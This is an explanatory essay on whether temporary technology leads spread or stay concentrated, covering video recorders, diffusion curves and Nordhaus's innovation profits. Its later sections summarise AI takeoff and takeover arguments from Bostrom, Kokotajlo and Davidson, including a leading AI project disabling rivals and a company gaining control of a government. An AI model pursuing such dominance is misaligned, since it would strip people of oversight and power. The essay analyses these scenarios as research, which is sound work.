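# Who benefits from a temporary lead in powerful technology: how leads spread to firms, states and households, or stay concentrated

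## What a temporary lead is and what it means for it to spread

A firm or a state has a lead in a technology when it can do something its rivals cannot yet do. The length of the lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now, which can range from a few months to decades. Economists, historians and strategists disagree about whether only the leader gains from a lead or whether its rivals, its customers and the wider public gain too. This debate is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but AI has revived it.

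The video recorder is an example of a temporary lead that spread. Ampex, a small California company, invented it in 1956 for television stations and charged more than $50,000. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) describes how Sony, Matsushita and Japan Victor (JVC) studied the Ampex machine, challenged its patents in Japanese courts and looked for ways to invent around them. In 1962, Ampex had still made about 75% of the recorders in use worldwide, but its customers were a few hundred broadcasters. Sony brought out a home machine, the Betamax, for about $800 in 1975, and JVC followed with its VHS format a year later. Ampex had a prototype home recorder but could not work out how to mass-produce it cheaply. According to *Selected Communications Media* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2003), 0.3% of American homes with a television had a video recorder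 in 1978, and 86.2% had one in 2001.

### Four things that can spread

When people say that a technology "spread", they may mean any of four things, and with the video recorder the four came apart.

Knowledge of how to make video recorders spread first. By the mid-1960s several Japanese firms and Philips in Europe had it, but hardly anyone else did, because a newcomer needed experience with audio tape recorders and years of investment in video. Access, meaning the chance to buy or use one, came a decade later and spread much further, into most homes.

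Income spread differently, and not only among the companies that made recorders. In 1984 Matsushita, JVC and Hitachi made 57% of the world's home video recorders, and Sony made 9%. The American company RCA had abandoned its own design and earned money by selling Matsushita's machines under its own name. By then Americans were also spending about a billion dollars a year on bought and rented tapes, so a good part of the income went to people who had nothing to do with making recorders.

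Power is the ability to set terms that others have to accept. Sony had the first good home video recorder, yet JVC's format became the standard, largely because JVC was better at recruiting other manufacturers. Japan's trade ministry tried to get the firms to agree on one format and failed. The film studios Universal and Disney sued Sony for selling a device that copied their broadcasts, but in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that taping a programme at home to watch later was fair use, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*

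Smartphones have followed a different pattern, in which access has spread but power over the platforms has stayed with two firms. Nearly everyone in Britain can get one, but The Independent reported that between 90 and 100% of the country's mobile devices run on either Apple's or Google's platform, and that people seldom switch between the two. In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Apple "strategic market status", which lets the regulator intervene in how a dominant company runs its business (CMA, *Apple's mobile platform*).

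### Firms, states and households

Any of the four can reach a rival firm, a rival state or a household, and a gain for one need not be a gain for the others. Ampex lost the market for home video recorders to Japanese firms. Japan gained an export industry, which from 1979 sold about 80% of its recorders abroad. American households also benefited, at least as viewers.

A household has four roles in relation to a technology, and it can benefit in one but not in another. As a user, it gets the product and whatever the product saves or adds. Its members are also workers, whose pay may rise or fall. It may be an owner, with a claim on profits through shares or a pension fund. As citizens, its members have some say over the rules and some exposure to whoever holds power. In 1987, about half of American homes with a television had gained from the video recorder as users. They had gained less as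 workers, since the factories were mostly in Japan, although the rental shops that had opened in every neighbourhood needed staff. As citizens, they had the Supreme Court's ruling on home recording.

### Why others can copy an idea and still lack the factory

Ampex's rivals could use its invention without stopping Ampex from using it. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property of ideas, which Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer*. Ideas are *nonrival*, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time without leaving less for others. One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a recipe of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children with diarrhoea. The recipe does not run short as more parents follow it. Machines, buildings, materials and people's working hours are *rival*, because a machine in use at one factory is not available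 to another.

The algebra is short. Let A stand for the stock of ideas, X for all the rival inputs, and Y for output, so that Y = F(A, X). A company that wants to double its output can build an identical second factory with identical workers and materials. It does not have to invent the product again, so

F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X).

If the company improves its ideas as well, output more than doubles:

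F(2A, 2X) > 2 × F(A, X).

One good idea therefore becomes more valuable the more factories, chips and people its holder can apply it to.

An inventor can use patents or secrecy to keep others from using an idea for a while. Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change*, calls technology a "nonrival, partially excludable good". A leader whose secret gets out still has the idea, but loses exclusive use of it and some of the profit.

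A follower that has the idea still needs the rival inputs. JVC invented VHS, but Cusumano and colleagues put its 1978 capacity at only 20,000 machines a month, against 100,000 at Matsushita. Matsushita had spent at least 14 months studying how to manufacture the design before formally adopting it. For AI the delays may be longer, and a follower with a stolen file might still need years to make much use of it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. Skilled people are scarce too, since an engineer cannot work full time for two laboratories. They also carry tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which others learn mainly by working beside them.

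### How fast things spread

Adoption, the decision of a particular firm, state or household to use a technology, tends to follow an S-shaped curve. A few people take it up, then many do in a short time, and then growth slows as few are left to join. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such a curve to the use of hybrid seed in each American state and in smaller farming districts. As Griliches (1960) later put it, three numbers are enough to summarise a large body of data: when adoption begins, how fast it goes and where it stops. The curve is the logistic function:

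s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here s(t) is the share of possible users who have the technology at time t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed of adoption, and m is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Griliches used the starting date instead of the midpoint, but given the speed, either one determines the other. The curve arises if people mostly pick up a technology from those who already have it. New adoptions are then rare at the start, when there are few people to learn from, and at the end, when few people are left to learn.

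American video recorders fit this shape fairly well. Between 1979 and 1985 the share of homes with one nearly doubled each year, from 0.5% to 20.9%. The largest jump, 15 percentage points, came in the year to February 1986, and after that each year added less. But early data on such a curve are a poor guide to where it will level off. Cusumano and colleagues report that forecasters in 1980 and 1981 typically expected ownership in the advanced countries to level off at 15 to 30% in the late 1980s. In 1988, 58% of American homes had a video recorder.

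The pattern holds well beyond corn and video. *Technological progress at national level* (Tankwa, Vasquez Bassat and colleagues, 2025) found that the logistic curve described 27 datasets on national adoption, that adoption has become faster over time, and that countries which start late often move faster than those which started early. But the curve counts who has a technology, not how much they use it, so two countries can both count as adopters and use it to very different degrees. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) covered about 115 technologies in over 150 countries and found that the logistic pattern did not hold for measures of how intensively a technology is used. It also found that countries differ about five times as much in their adoption of a typical technology as in income per person.

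For the distance between a leader and a follower, the simplest assumption is that the gap closes by a constant proportion each year. If the gap starts at g₀ and shrinks at rate λ, then

g(t) = g₀ × e^(−λt), and its half-life is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 / λ.

In Sytsma's example, a technology gap closes at a rate of 0.14 a year, which gives it a half-life of about five years. At 0.30, the fastest rate for a technology gap in Sytsma's simulations, the half-life is a little over two years. These gaps are measured in logarithms, so halving one means taking the square root of the ratio between the two sides. A leader with technology four times as good as the follower's would have technology twice as good after one half-life and 1.4 times as good after two. The constant rate is a simplification, because followers may catch up faster when they are far behind, as Sytsma allows, and some gaps do not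 shrink at all.

### A lead in months and a gap in capability

In the autumn of 1977, Matsushita had a video recorder that could tape for four hours, while Sony's could tape for two. Sony did not pass four hours until March 1979. Matsushita's lead in time was about a year and a half, and its lead in capability, on this one measure, began as a factor of two. The two are easy to confuse, but in a fast-moving field a short lead in time can mean a very large gap in capability.

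Suppose that capability doubles every D months, and that the follower travels the same path as the leader but L months behind. At time t the leader's capability is proportional to 2^(t/D) and the follower's to 2^((t − L)/D). Divide one by the other and the date drops out:

capability ratio = 2^(L/D)

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
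| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

Sytsma uses 2025 estimates by Eth and Davidson that recent progress in AI software has had the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months. By the same estimates, the doubling time could fall to one or two months if AI systems took over AI research. A laboratory with the same six-month lead would then have an advantage of between eight and 64 times, rather than twofold.

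The 64 is a multiple of computing power, or of software improvements equivalent to it, not of useful work. Nobody knows how closely results in the wider economy would track it. The formula also assumes that the follower speeds up along with the leader, after the same delay. If the follower didn't speed up, its lag in months would grow too. Sytsma's own calculation is more conservative because it counts only half of software progress towards the general quality of a country's technology, and assumes that only a quarter of any speed-up would survive copying as a lasting gap between rivals.

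### Four views of what happens next

One view is that competition erodes the lead as rivals copy the technology and prices fall, so users end up with most of the gain. A second is that the lead compounds, because better technology brings in the money and experience to improve it further, until rivals cannot catch up and the leader may even have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. Third, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the rise of great powers*, as summarized by Meacci (2025), that a state's economic position depends more on spreading a general-purpose technology (one used across most of the economy, such as electricity) through many industries than on inventing it. A fourth view is that households will get the products but lose income and power, as payments that once went to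 workers go to whoever owns the machines.

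## The view that competition erodes leads and passes the gains to users

If a company finds a way to make a product for $90 when every other manufacturer spends $100, it can charge just under $100, a price at which its rivals would lose money, and keep nearly $10 on each sale. Economists call this a *Schumpeterian profit*, after Joseph Schumpeter. It is profit above the ordinary return a firm can expect on its investment and risk.

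The profit attracts other firms. They take the product apart, read the patents, hire away some of the staff or look for another way to get the same result. Once several of them can also produce for about $90, each can win customers by charging a little less than the others, and the price gradually falls towards $90. Buyers now keep the $10. This doesn't require the leader to be generous, and the government has little to do except keep the market open to newcomers.

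Buyers can gain even before anyone has copied the leader. Darby and Zucker (2006), in *Innovation, Competition and Welfare-Enhancing Monopoly*, argue that if an advantage is large enough, the leader profits most by cutting its price enough to drive out every firm using the old technology. If the cost in the example had fallen to $20, the company might earn more by selling many more units at $60 than by selling to the existing customers at $99. They also object to comparing a monopolist's price with the price under free copying, arguing that without the hope of profit, nobody would have paid for the development and buyers would still have the old technology.

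### How rivals find out, and what copying costs them

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 American lines of business how firms learn about a competitor's new technology. The managers rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning about a rival's technology | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Doing one's own research | 5.00 | 4.76 |
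| Taking the product apart | 4.83 | 4.07 |
| Buying a licence | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Reading patents | 4.01 | 3.88 |
| Talking to the rival's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Departing staff were rated only moderately useful on average for learning about new processes, but personal contacts were the best way to learn about them in 43 of the 130 lines of business. Engineers also share knowledge without changing jobs: *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes informal networks in which engineers at competing firms, who often know each other from conferences, trade proprietary know-how. But Fadeev, an economist at Duke University, argues that firms have considerable control over their knowledge and share it selectively, mainly with suppliers and customers.

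Rivals learn of a new technology sooner than they can match it. *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield's review of three decades of research, includes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitating a product cost on average about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% of the time. Results varied widely, and for about one product in seven, copying cost as much as inventing or more, often because the innovator had know-how that no patent disclosed. In a survey of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally heard of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

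Patents slow imitators less than one might expect. In the 48-product study, competitors had copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The companies estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11%, though by about 30% in drugs. The managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues thought that a head start protected a new product better than a patent did, and that the main weakness of patents was the ease of legally "inventing around" them. In 89 of 129 industries, the typical estimate was that a competitor would need one to three years to duplicate a major new product without a patent. In another 25, it was a year or less.

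Copying also seems to have become faster over the twentieth century. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major new products and measured the time between a product's launch and the arrival of competitors. This averaged almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the change to easier movement of knowledge and skills between firms. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure the spread of technology between firms, and puts the most common lag at 4.8 years. Users can also be slow to adopt new technology. Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing to start using an important new technique.

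Mansfield and colleagues found that 17 industrial innovations brought good returns to the firms that made them and higher returns to society as a whole. The median annual return on investment was 25% for the firm and 56% for society. The National Science Foundation commissioned two studies of 20 innovations each to check the result. One found returns of 36% for the firm and 70% for society, and the other found 24% and 99%.

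### Nordhaus's estimate for a whole economy

A few dozen products may not be typical. The economist William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, tried to measure the split for all American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. (Farming was left out because land makes up so much of its capital.)

Nordhaus starts from a cost that falls from C₀ to C₁. The innovator can keep a fraction α of the saving, which Nordhaus calls the appropriability ratio, so the new price is

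P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁).

With α at 7%, the company in the example above would charge $90.70, keeping 70 cents of the $10 saving and passing $9.30 to its customers. The 70 cents then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the method and better products appear. Nordhaus assumes it decays at a constant rate λ, so after θ years the innovator keeps α × e^(−λθ) of the saving. At a decay rate of 20% a year, the 70 cents falls to 57 cents after one year, 26 cents after five years and less than 10 cents after ten years.

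Real businesses innovate all the time, so at any moment they earn a little from many past innovations. If productivity grows at a steady rate h, costs θ years ago were e^(hθ) times what they are today, and the innovations of that time saved h × e^(hθ) for each dollar of today's cost. Multiplying by what the innovator still keeps, and adding up over all past years, gives the profit margin μ that comes from innovation:

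μ = ∫ α × h × e^(−(λ − h)θ) dθ = αh / (λ − h), with θ running from zero to infinity.

Nobody can observe α directly, so Nordhaus estimated it from profit margins. If innovators keep much of what they create, margins across the economy should be higher when productivity is growing quickly. He compared official figures for capital owners' income relative to total costs with the growth of multifactor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In one version, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with an extra 0.39 points of margin. Multiplying that by the decay rate of 0.20 gives an α of 7.8%. Eight versions, some with annual data and some with ten-year averages, gave estimates between 5.9% and 10.4%, and Nordhaus settled on 7%.

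Nordhaus assumed the 20% decay rate because it fits data on how long firms keep renewing their patents. Other estimates range from 10 to 25%. An attempt to estimate the rate from the productivity data failed badly and even produced negative values, probably because profits and productivity both rise and fall with the business cycle.

On these figures, profits from innovation were 0.4 to 0.7% of output and 3.8% of all corporate profits over the period. Nordhaus wrote that American capitalism grinds these profits "into such a fine powder" that they hardly show up in the national statistics. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion.

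### The arithmetic behind the 2.2%

The 7% is only the innovator's share at the start. Over the whole life of an innovation the share is smaller, because the profit fades while the saving goes on. Nordhaus discounts future gains at 10% a year (r) and lets the economy grow at 3% (g). If the saving is worth $1 a year at first, then

total gain = 1 / (r − g) = 1 / 0.07 = $14.29

innovator's part = α / (r − g + λ) = 0.07 / 0.27 = $0.26

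The innovator's share is 0.26 / 14.29, or 1.8%. Leaving out growth raises it to 2.3%. Nordhaus's published figure of 2.2% lies between the two, but he does not show the calculation. His other estimates of α and λ give shares from 1.3% to 3.3%.

The same formula shows what would happen if leads lasted longer or innovators could keep more at the start.

| Case | Initial share | Decay per year | Lifetime share with 3% growth | Lifetime share without growth |
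|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's central figures | 7% | 20% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Imitation takes twice as long | 7% | 10% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Innovator starts with half the gain | 50% | 20% | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 50% | 10% | 21% | 25% |

Even if nobody ever copied the innovator, its share would be only 7%, because that is all it could keep in the first year. The initial share matters much more than the speed of copying, but an innovator that began with half the gain would still leave at least 83% of it to others.

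The second row applies to a world where imitation is slower, not to an error in Nordhaus's decay rate. If he should have used a rate of 10%, the same American data would imply an initial share of 3.9% instead of 7.8%, and the lifetime share would change little.

The 2.2% also leaves out the normal return on research, so a firm that recovers its costs and earns an ordinary return on them counts as having kept nothing. Darby and Zucker put research spending in the leading innovative countries at 2% of national income or more, which is several times the extra profit that Nordhaus found. Leaving out the normal return is one reason Mansfield's innovators could earn 25% a year in an economy where innovators as a group kept almost none of the surplus.

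The estimate was bad news for shareholders. Nordhaus calculated that if internet and computer companies could keep most of the value they created, they would have been worth about $5.8 trillion more, which would have justified the rise in their value between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 7%, the justified increase was $410 billion.

### Hanson on innovation in small pieces

All this assumes that rivals start close enough behind to copy. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that they nearly always do, because innovation is seldom "lumpy". In Hanson's view, most of its value comes from many small improvements rather than a few big ones. Writing about AI in 2018, Hanson expected very rapid change once machines could replace most workers, but thought it would spread across the world instead of staying inside one system.

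Luck produces smaller relative leads when progress comes from many small improvements than when it comes from a few large ones. Suppose two equally good laboratories find improvements of equal size at random, and each can expect to find n of them in a given period. The typical difference between their totals is the square root of 2n. If n is 4, the gap is about 2.8 improvements, or 70% of what each expected to find. If n is 400, the gap is about 28, or 7%. When improvements are many and small, a laboratory therefore has to be better at almost everything to get far ahead. It will also lack improvements that others have found, which gives it a reason to buy or copy them.

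In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that intelligence is more likely to resemble living organisms and industry, which improve through many small advances, than an academic subject reducible to a few simple ideas. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he argues that the fear of a single all-powerful AI repeats the mistake of Marx and Engels, who expected every industry to end up with one monopolist. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson estimated a chance of much less than 1% that one AI system would outgrow the rest while its goals changed radically. He thinks this would require a rare combination of individually rare conditions, in which an AI system made an unusually large advance that was useful for almost everything and its owner kept the advance secret for a long time.

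Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued with Hanson about this, offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, since it learned Go without any human knowledge of the game and soon played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's view of how earthquakes are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test using citations. If AI research were unusually lumpy, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations, but citations follow much the same pattern in most fields. The test is weak, as Hanson partly conceded, because every field will look alike if citations depend on how a paper ranks within its field and not on how big an advance it makes.

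Nuclear weapons are a more serious difficulty, and Hanson accepts them as an exception. A commenter on the 2018 post pointed out that many small improvements went into the first bomb, none of which produced an explosion on its own. The yield went from nothing to about 20 kilotons in one step. Small steps in research can therefore produce a sudden change in what the leader can do, and even a short lead can mean a large gap in capability.

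### Averages, power and different kinds of users

The 2.2% is an average over half a century of American business, and industries differ widely. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) gives two contrasting examples: nobody can own an improvement in weather forecasting, so its users get all the benefit, while a drug company with a strong patent may capture a large part. The average also comes from a period when rivals could usually enter a market, hire each other's staff and buy each other's products. Nordhaus's data stop in 2001, and the gap between leading firms and the rest has since widened in many industries, which a later section examines.

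Profit is a poor measure of power. A firm can earn modest margins and still decide what its customers and suppliers may do. A government may gain power from a new weapon without earning anything from it, and there are no buyers to benefit from lower prices. Selling is also a major reason that knowledge leaks. Managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues thought secrecy worked better for processes than for products (4.3 against 3.6 out of 7), since a company has to hand its products over to buyers. If a company uses a technology only on its own premises, rivals have no product to take apart, although Mansfield found that information about processes leaked too.

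The users who gain may be firms rather than households. Mansfield's returns to society count a factory's saving from a new machine the same way as a family's saving. Households benefit from the factory's saving only if competition forces it to lower its own prices. Nordhaus's figures give some evidence that this happened, because they cover the profits of the whole business sector. If the firms that bought new machines had kept the savings, margins should have risen more with productivity than they did. But the figures do not show which households gained, and they leave out gains to users abroad. Households clearly did benefit from the falling price of artificial light, which a later section discusses.

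The view also depends on rivals copying faster than the leader improves. In Nordhaus's formula, the margin αh / (λ − h) stays small only while productivity growth (h) is much slower than the decay of old profits (λ). Across American business, productivity grew by little more than 1% a year, while the decay rate was 20%. With the same α and λ, a firm would have a margin of 7% if its productivity grew by 10% a year, and 21% if it grew by 15%. At 20% or more, prices would still fall, but the leader's costs would fall faster, so its margin would keep growing. Darby and Zucker describe a similar pattern, in which the best innovators stay dominant for long periods by innovating repeatedly, even though rivals eventually copy each innovation. Nordhaus expected profits in fast-moving industries to decay faster too, since imitators quickly followed internet companies. Whether imitation is fast enough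 to keep margins small depends on how much the leader's head start helps it make the next improvement.

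## The view that a lead can grow until rivals cannot catch up

A head start usually helps a company make its next improvement by bringing in money, staff and experience. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that AI could help far more, because a system good enough at AI research could do most of the work of improving itself. The first project to build such a system might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to dominate the whole world, though the project could choose not to use it.

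### Bostrom's comparison of two lengths of time

Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human a *take-off*, and describes its speed with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort, but at a point Bostrom calls the *crossover*, the system starts to supply most of it. After that, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next, and if recalcitrance stays the same, ability grows exponentially.

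Whether one project gets far ahead of the others depends on how long the take-off lasts compared with the usual lag between rivals. Bostrom looked at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union thought strategically important, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that the lag between the two countries ranged from about one month to five years. If a take-off lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts for some period in between, either outcome is possible.

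A short lag can matter even if the take-offs overlap. In Bostrom's example, a take-off lasts a year: nine months to the crossover and another three to "strong superintelligence". A project with a six-month lead gets there in month 12. Its rival, which started in month 6, reaches the crossover in month 15 and strong superintelligence in month 18. Bostrom thinks the leader could use the time in between to disable the competing projects. The leader's advantage depends on the capability gap, not on who arrives first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not make the United States supreme if Chinese systems always remained nearly as good.

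Bostrom accepts that copying works against the leader, but he doubts that it always helps a follower more the further behind it is. A racing cyclist can shelter behind another rider only when close behind. Similarly, a follower may fall so far behind that it can no longer understand the leader's discoveries or use them on its older equipment. An AI project might also leak less than a human one, since a competitor could not hire away its software as it could an unhappy employee.

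In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) points out a difficulty for this view early in the take-off. Until an AI system drives most of its own improvement, that improvement comes mainly from outside, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country with only today's systems without overwhelming one whose AI was slightly behind.

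The argument has nevertheless become influential. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI rapidly improves itself. It also quotes a prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

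In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate even without a take-off in weeks. Many people who don't expect such a fast take-off conclude that no project could. For the sake of argument, Kokotajlo accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

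Kokotajlo started from the history of weapons. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier, and suggests Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910. This is uncertain, because the German army might have run out of fuel and parts that the industry of 1910 could not supply. If a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in future, and leads of that length are fairly common.

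The leader also has to keep its lead. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use its own secret discoveries and everything public. The project with the most secret discoveries therefore has more to work with than any single rival and makes new discoveries slightly faster, even if the rest of the world combined discovers far more.

Kokotajlo thought a company could keep its secrets for long enough, because leaks and spying depend largely on people and institutions, which would not become 10 or 100 times faster. Investors might also support a company for years while it sold little, as DeepMind's parent company was then doing at a cost of about a billion dollars a year. In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet", and a one-year lead shrinks to six months as some secrets escape. He says that six months would then be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100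 times the speed, it would be like 5 to 50 years, so only the faster part of his range reaches the 30 years he thinks necessary.

### The mistake, and what survives it

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says his "big mistake" was to confuse a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

If a leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 new ideas a year, the rival needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 100 ideas a year and closes the same gap in less than four months. The leader would then need 300 secret ideas to keep a three-year lead.

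A leader could keep pulling further ahead if it made all its discoveries itself and shared none. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars and providing most of their acceleration. The distance still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks dramatically.

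A reader asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the size of the lead in ideas instead of years, and Kokotajlo answered that perhaps it should. In the example, the leader faces the same difficulty by either measure. It starts with 30 secret ideas and needs 300, the equivalent of 30 years of progress at the old speed, so it has to increase its stock tenfold while most new discoveries are open to everyone. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a period is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

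He still believes that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. But he allows for an exception if a single company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a take-off lasting several years, which he thinks would probably be enough. The company would not have to defeat the American government in a war, because it might gain control of the government through lobbying and political campaigns. The 30% is a guess, not a result of the model. This version of the argument depends on how much of the world's progress the leader makes by itself and keeps secret.

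### How one country might outgrow the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output through economic growth, without attacking anyone.

A country's lead does not grow in proportional terms if it and its rivals grow exponentially at the same rate. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 3% a year, it will still be eight times the size in a century. But Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI can do essentially all human cognitive work (AGI) and robots can do the physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output to build still more. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

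In his simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. If Y is output and k is a constant, then dY/dt = k × Y². With a starting size of Y₀, the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t).

If two countries start with sizes of 3 and 1, and k is 0.01, the larger economy initially grows at 3% a year and the smaller at 1%.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
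|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3% | 1.00 | 1.0% | 3 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.3% | 1.11 | 1.1% | 3.9 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 7.5% | 1.25 | 1.25% | 6 |
| 30 | 30 | 30% | 1.43 | 1.4% | 21 |
| 33 | 300 | 300% | 1.49 | 1.5% | 201 |

The larger country's share of their combined output rises from 75% to more than 99%. A few months after year 33, the formula makes its output infinite, so the model must fail before then, when the country reaches some physical or technical limit. The result matters only if growth becomes extremely fast before the country reaches that limit. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything, and that the most advanced technology might allow it to double in weeks.

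The smaller country reaches the larger one's starting size after about 67 years, and it stays about 67 years behind after that. In a less extreme example from Davidson, one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at about 3% a year, so the larger is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years and the follower is still 14 years behind, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. But the follower may not stay 14 years behind if it can copy, and Kokotajlo's first argument was wrong on this point.

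### Trade and the need for other countries

Davidson himself raises several objections, beginning with trade. In the model, each country grows alone, but countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if the other 75% traded as one bloc, it would be the smaller economy in the table.

Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else, and he thinks the United States could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If AI raised America's output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving America about 73% of the total. The same increase would give China two thirds. Alternatively, the United States could form a bloc with the European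 Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, since together they already have slightly more than half.

The British example only weakly supports this view. The eightfold rise took four centuries, and by the end, 92% of world output still came from elsewhere.

Another problem is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised work in many countries, including machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that cut itself off would have to work out much of this for itself. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might reduce output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so, and would soon recover if its economy was doubling every year or faster. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get a deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

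This assumes that both sides lose equally. Suppose America has 60% of world output and the rest of the world has 40%. If a break in trade cuts American output to a third of its former level and everyone else's to half, each side is left with 20% of the original world total, and America has lost its majority. The country that leaves may well suffer more, because the others can still trade with each other.

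### Copying is the hardest objection

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that rivals can copy the leader. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for long periods, partly because they could adopt technologies developed elsewhere. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build, because it included a graph showing that performance improved when the model did more computing on a question. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of a system they pay to use, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

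*Against racing to AGI* adds that a well-funded state could catch up without repeating the work by stealing a leading model's trained parameters, provided it had the skill to use and improve them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also argues that advantages in AI have been eroding quickly, and gives more efficient computing as a main reason.

A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would therefore have to stop its companies from selling much of what they made abroad. Each sale would make the country richer but would also teach foreigners something about the technology. Companies have little reason to prevent this, since they receive the payment while the country loses part of its lead. Davidson thinks such a ban would also conflict with American values, because it would shut out friendly democracies and make everyone, including Americans, poorer for a time.

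He expects a good deal of copying by default, mainly because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. AI can supply designs and instructions, but people and machines still have to make things. American AI systems might, for example, tell workers in Germany how to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains, but a single American company could charge much more. If the US government banned such services, American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

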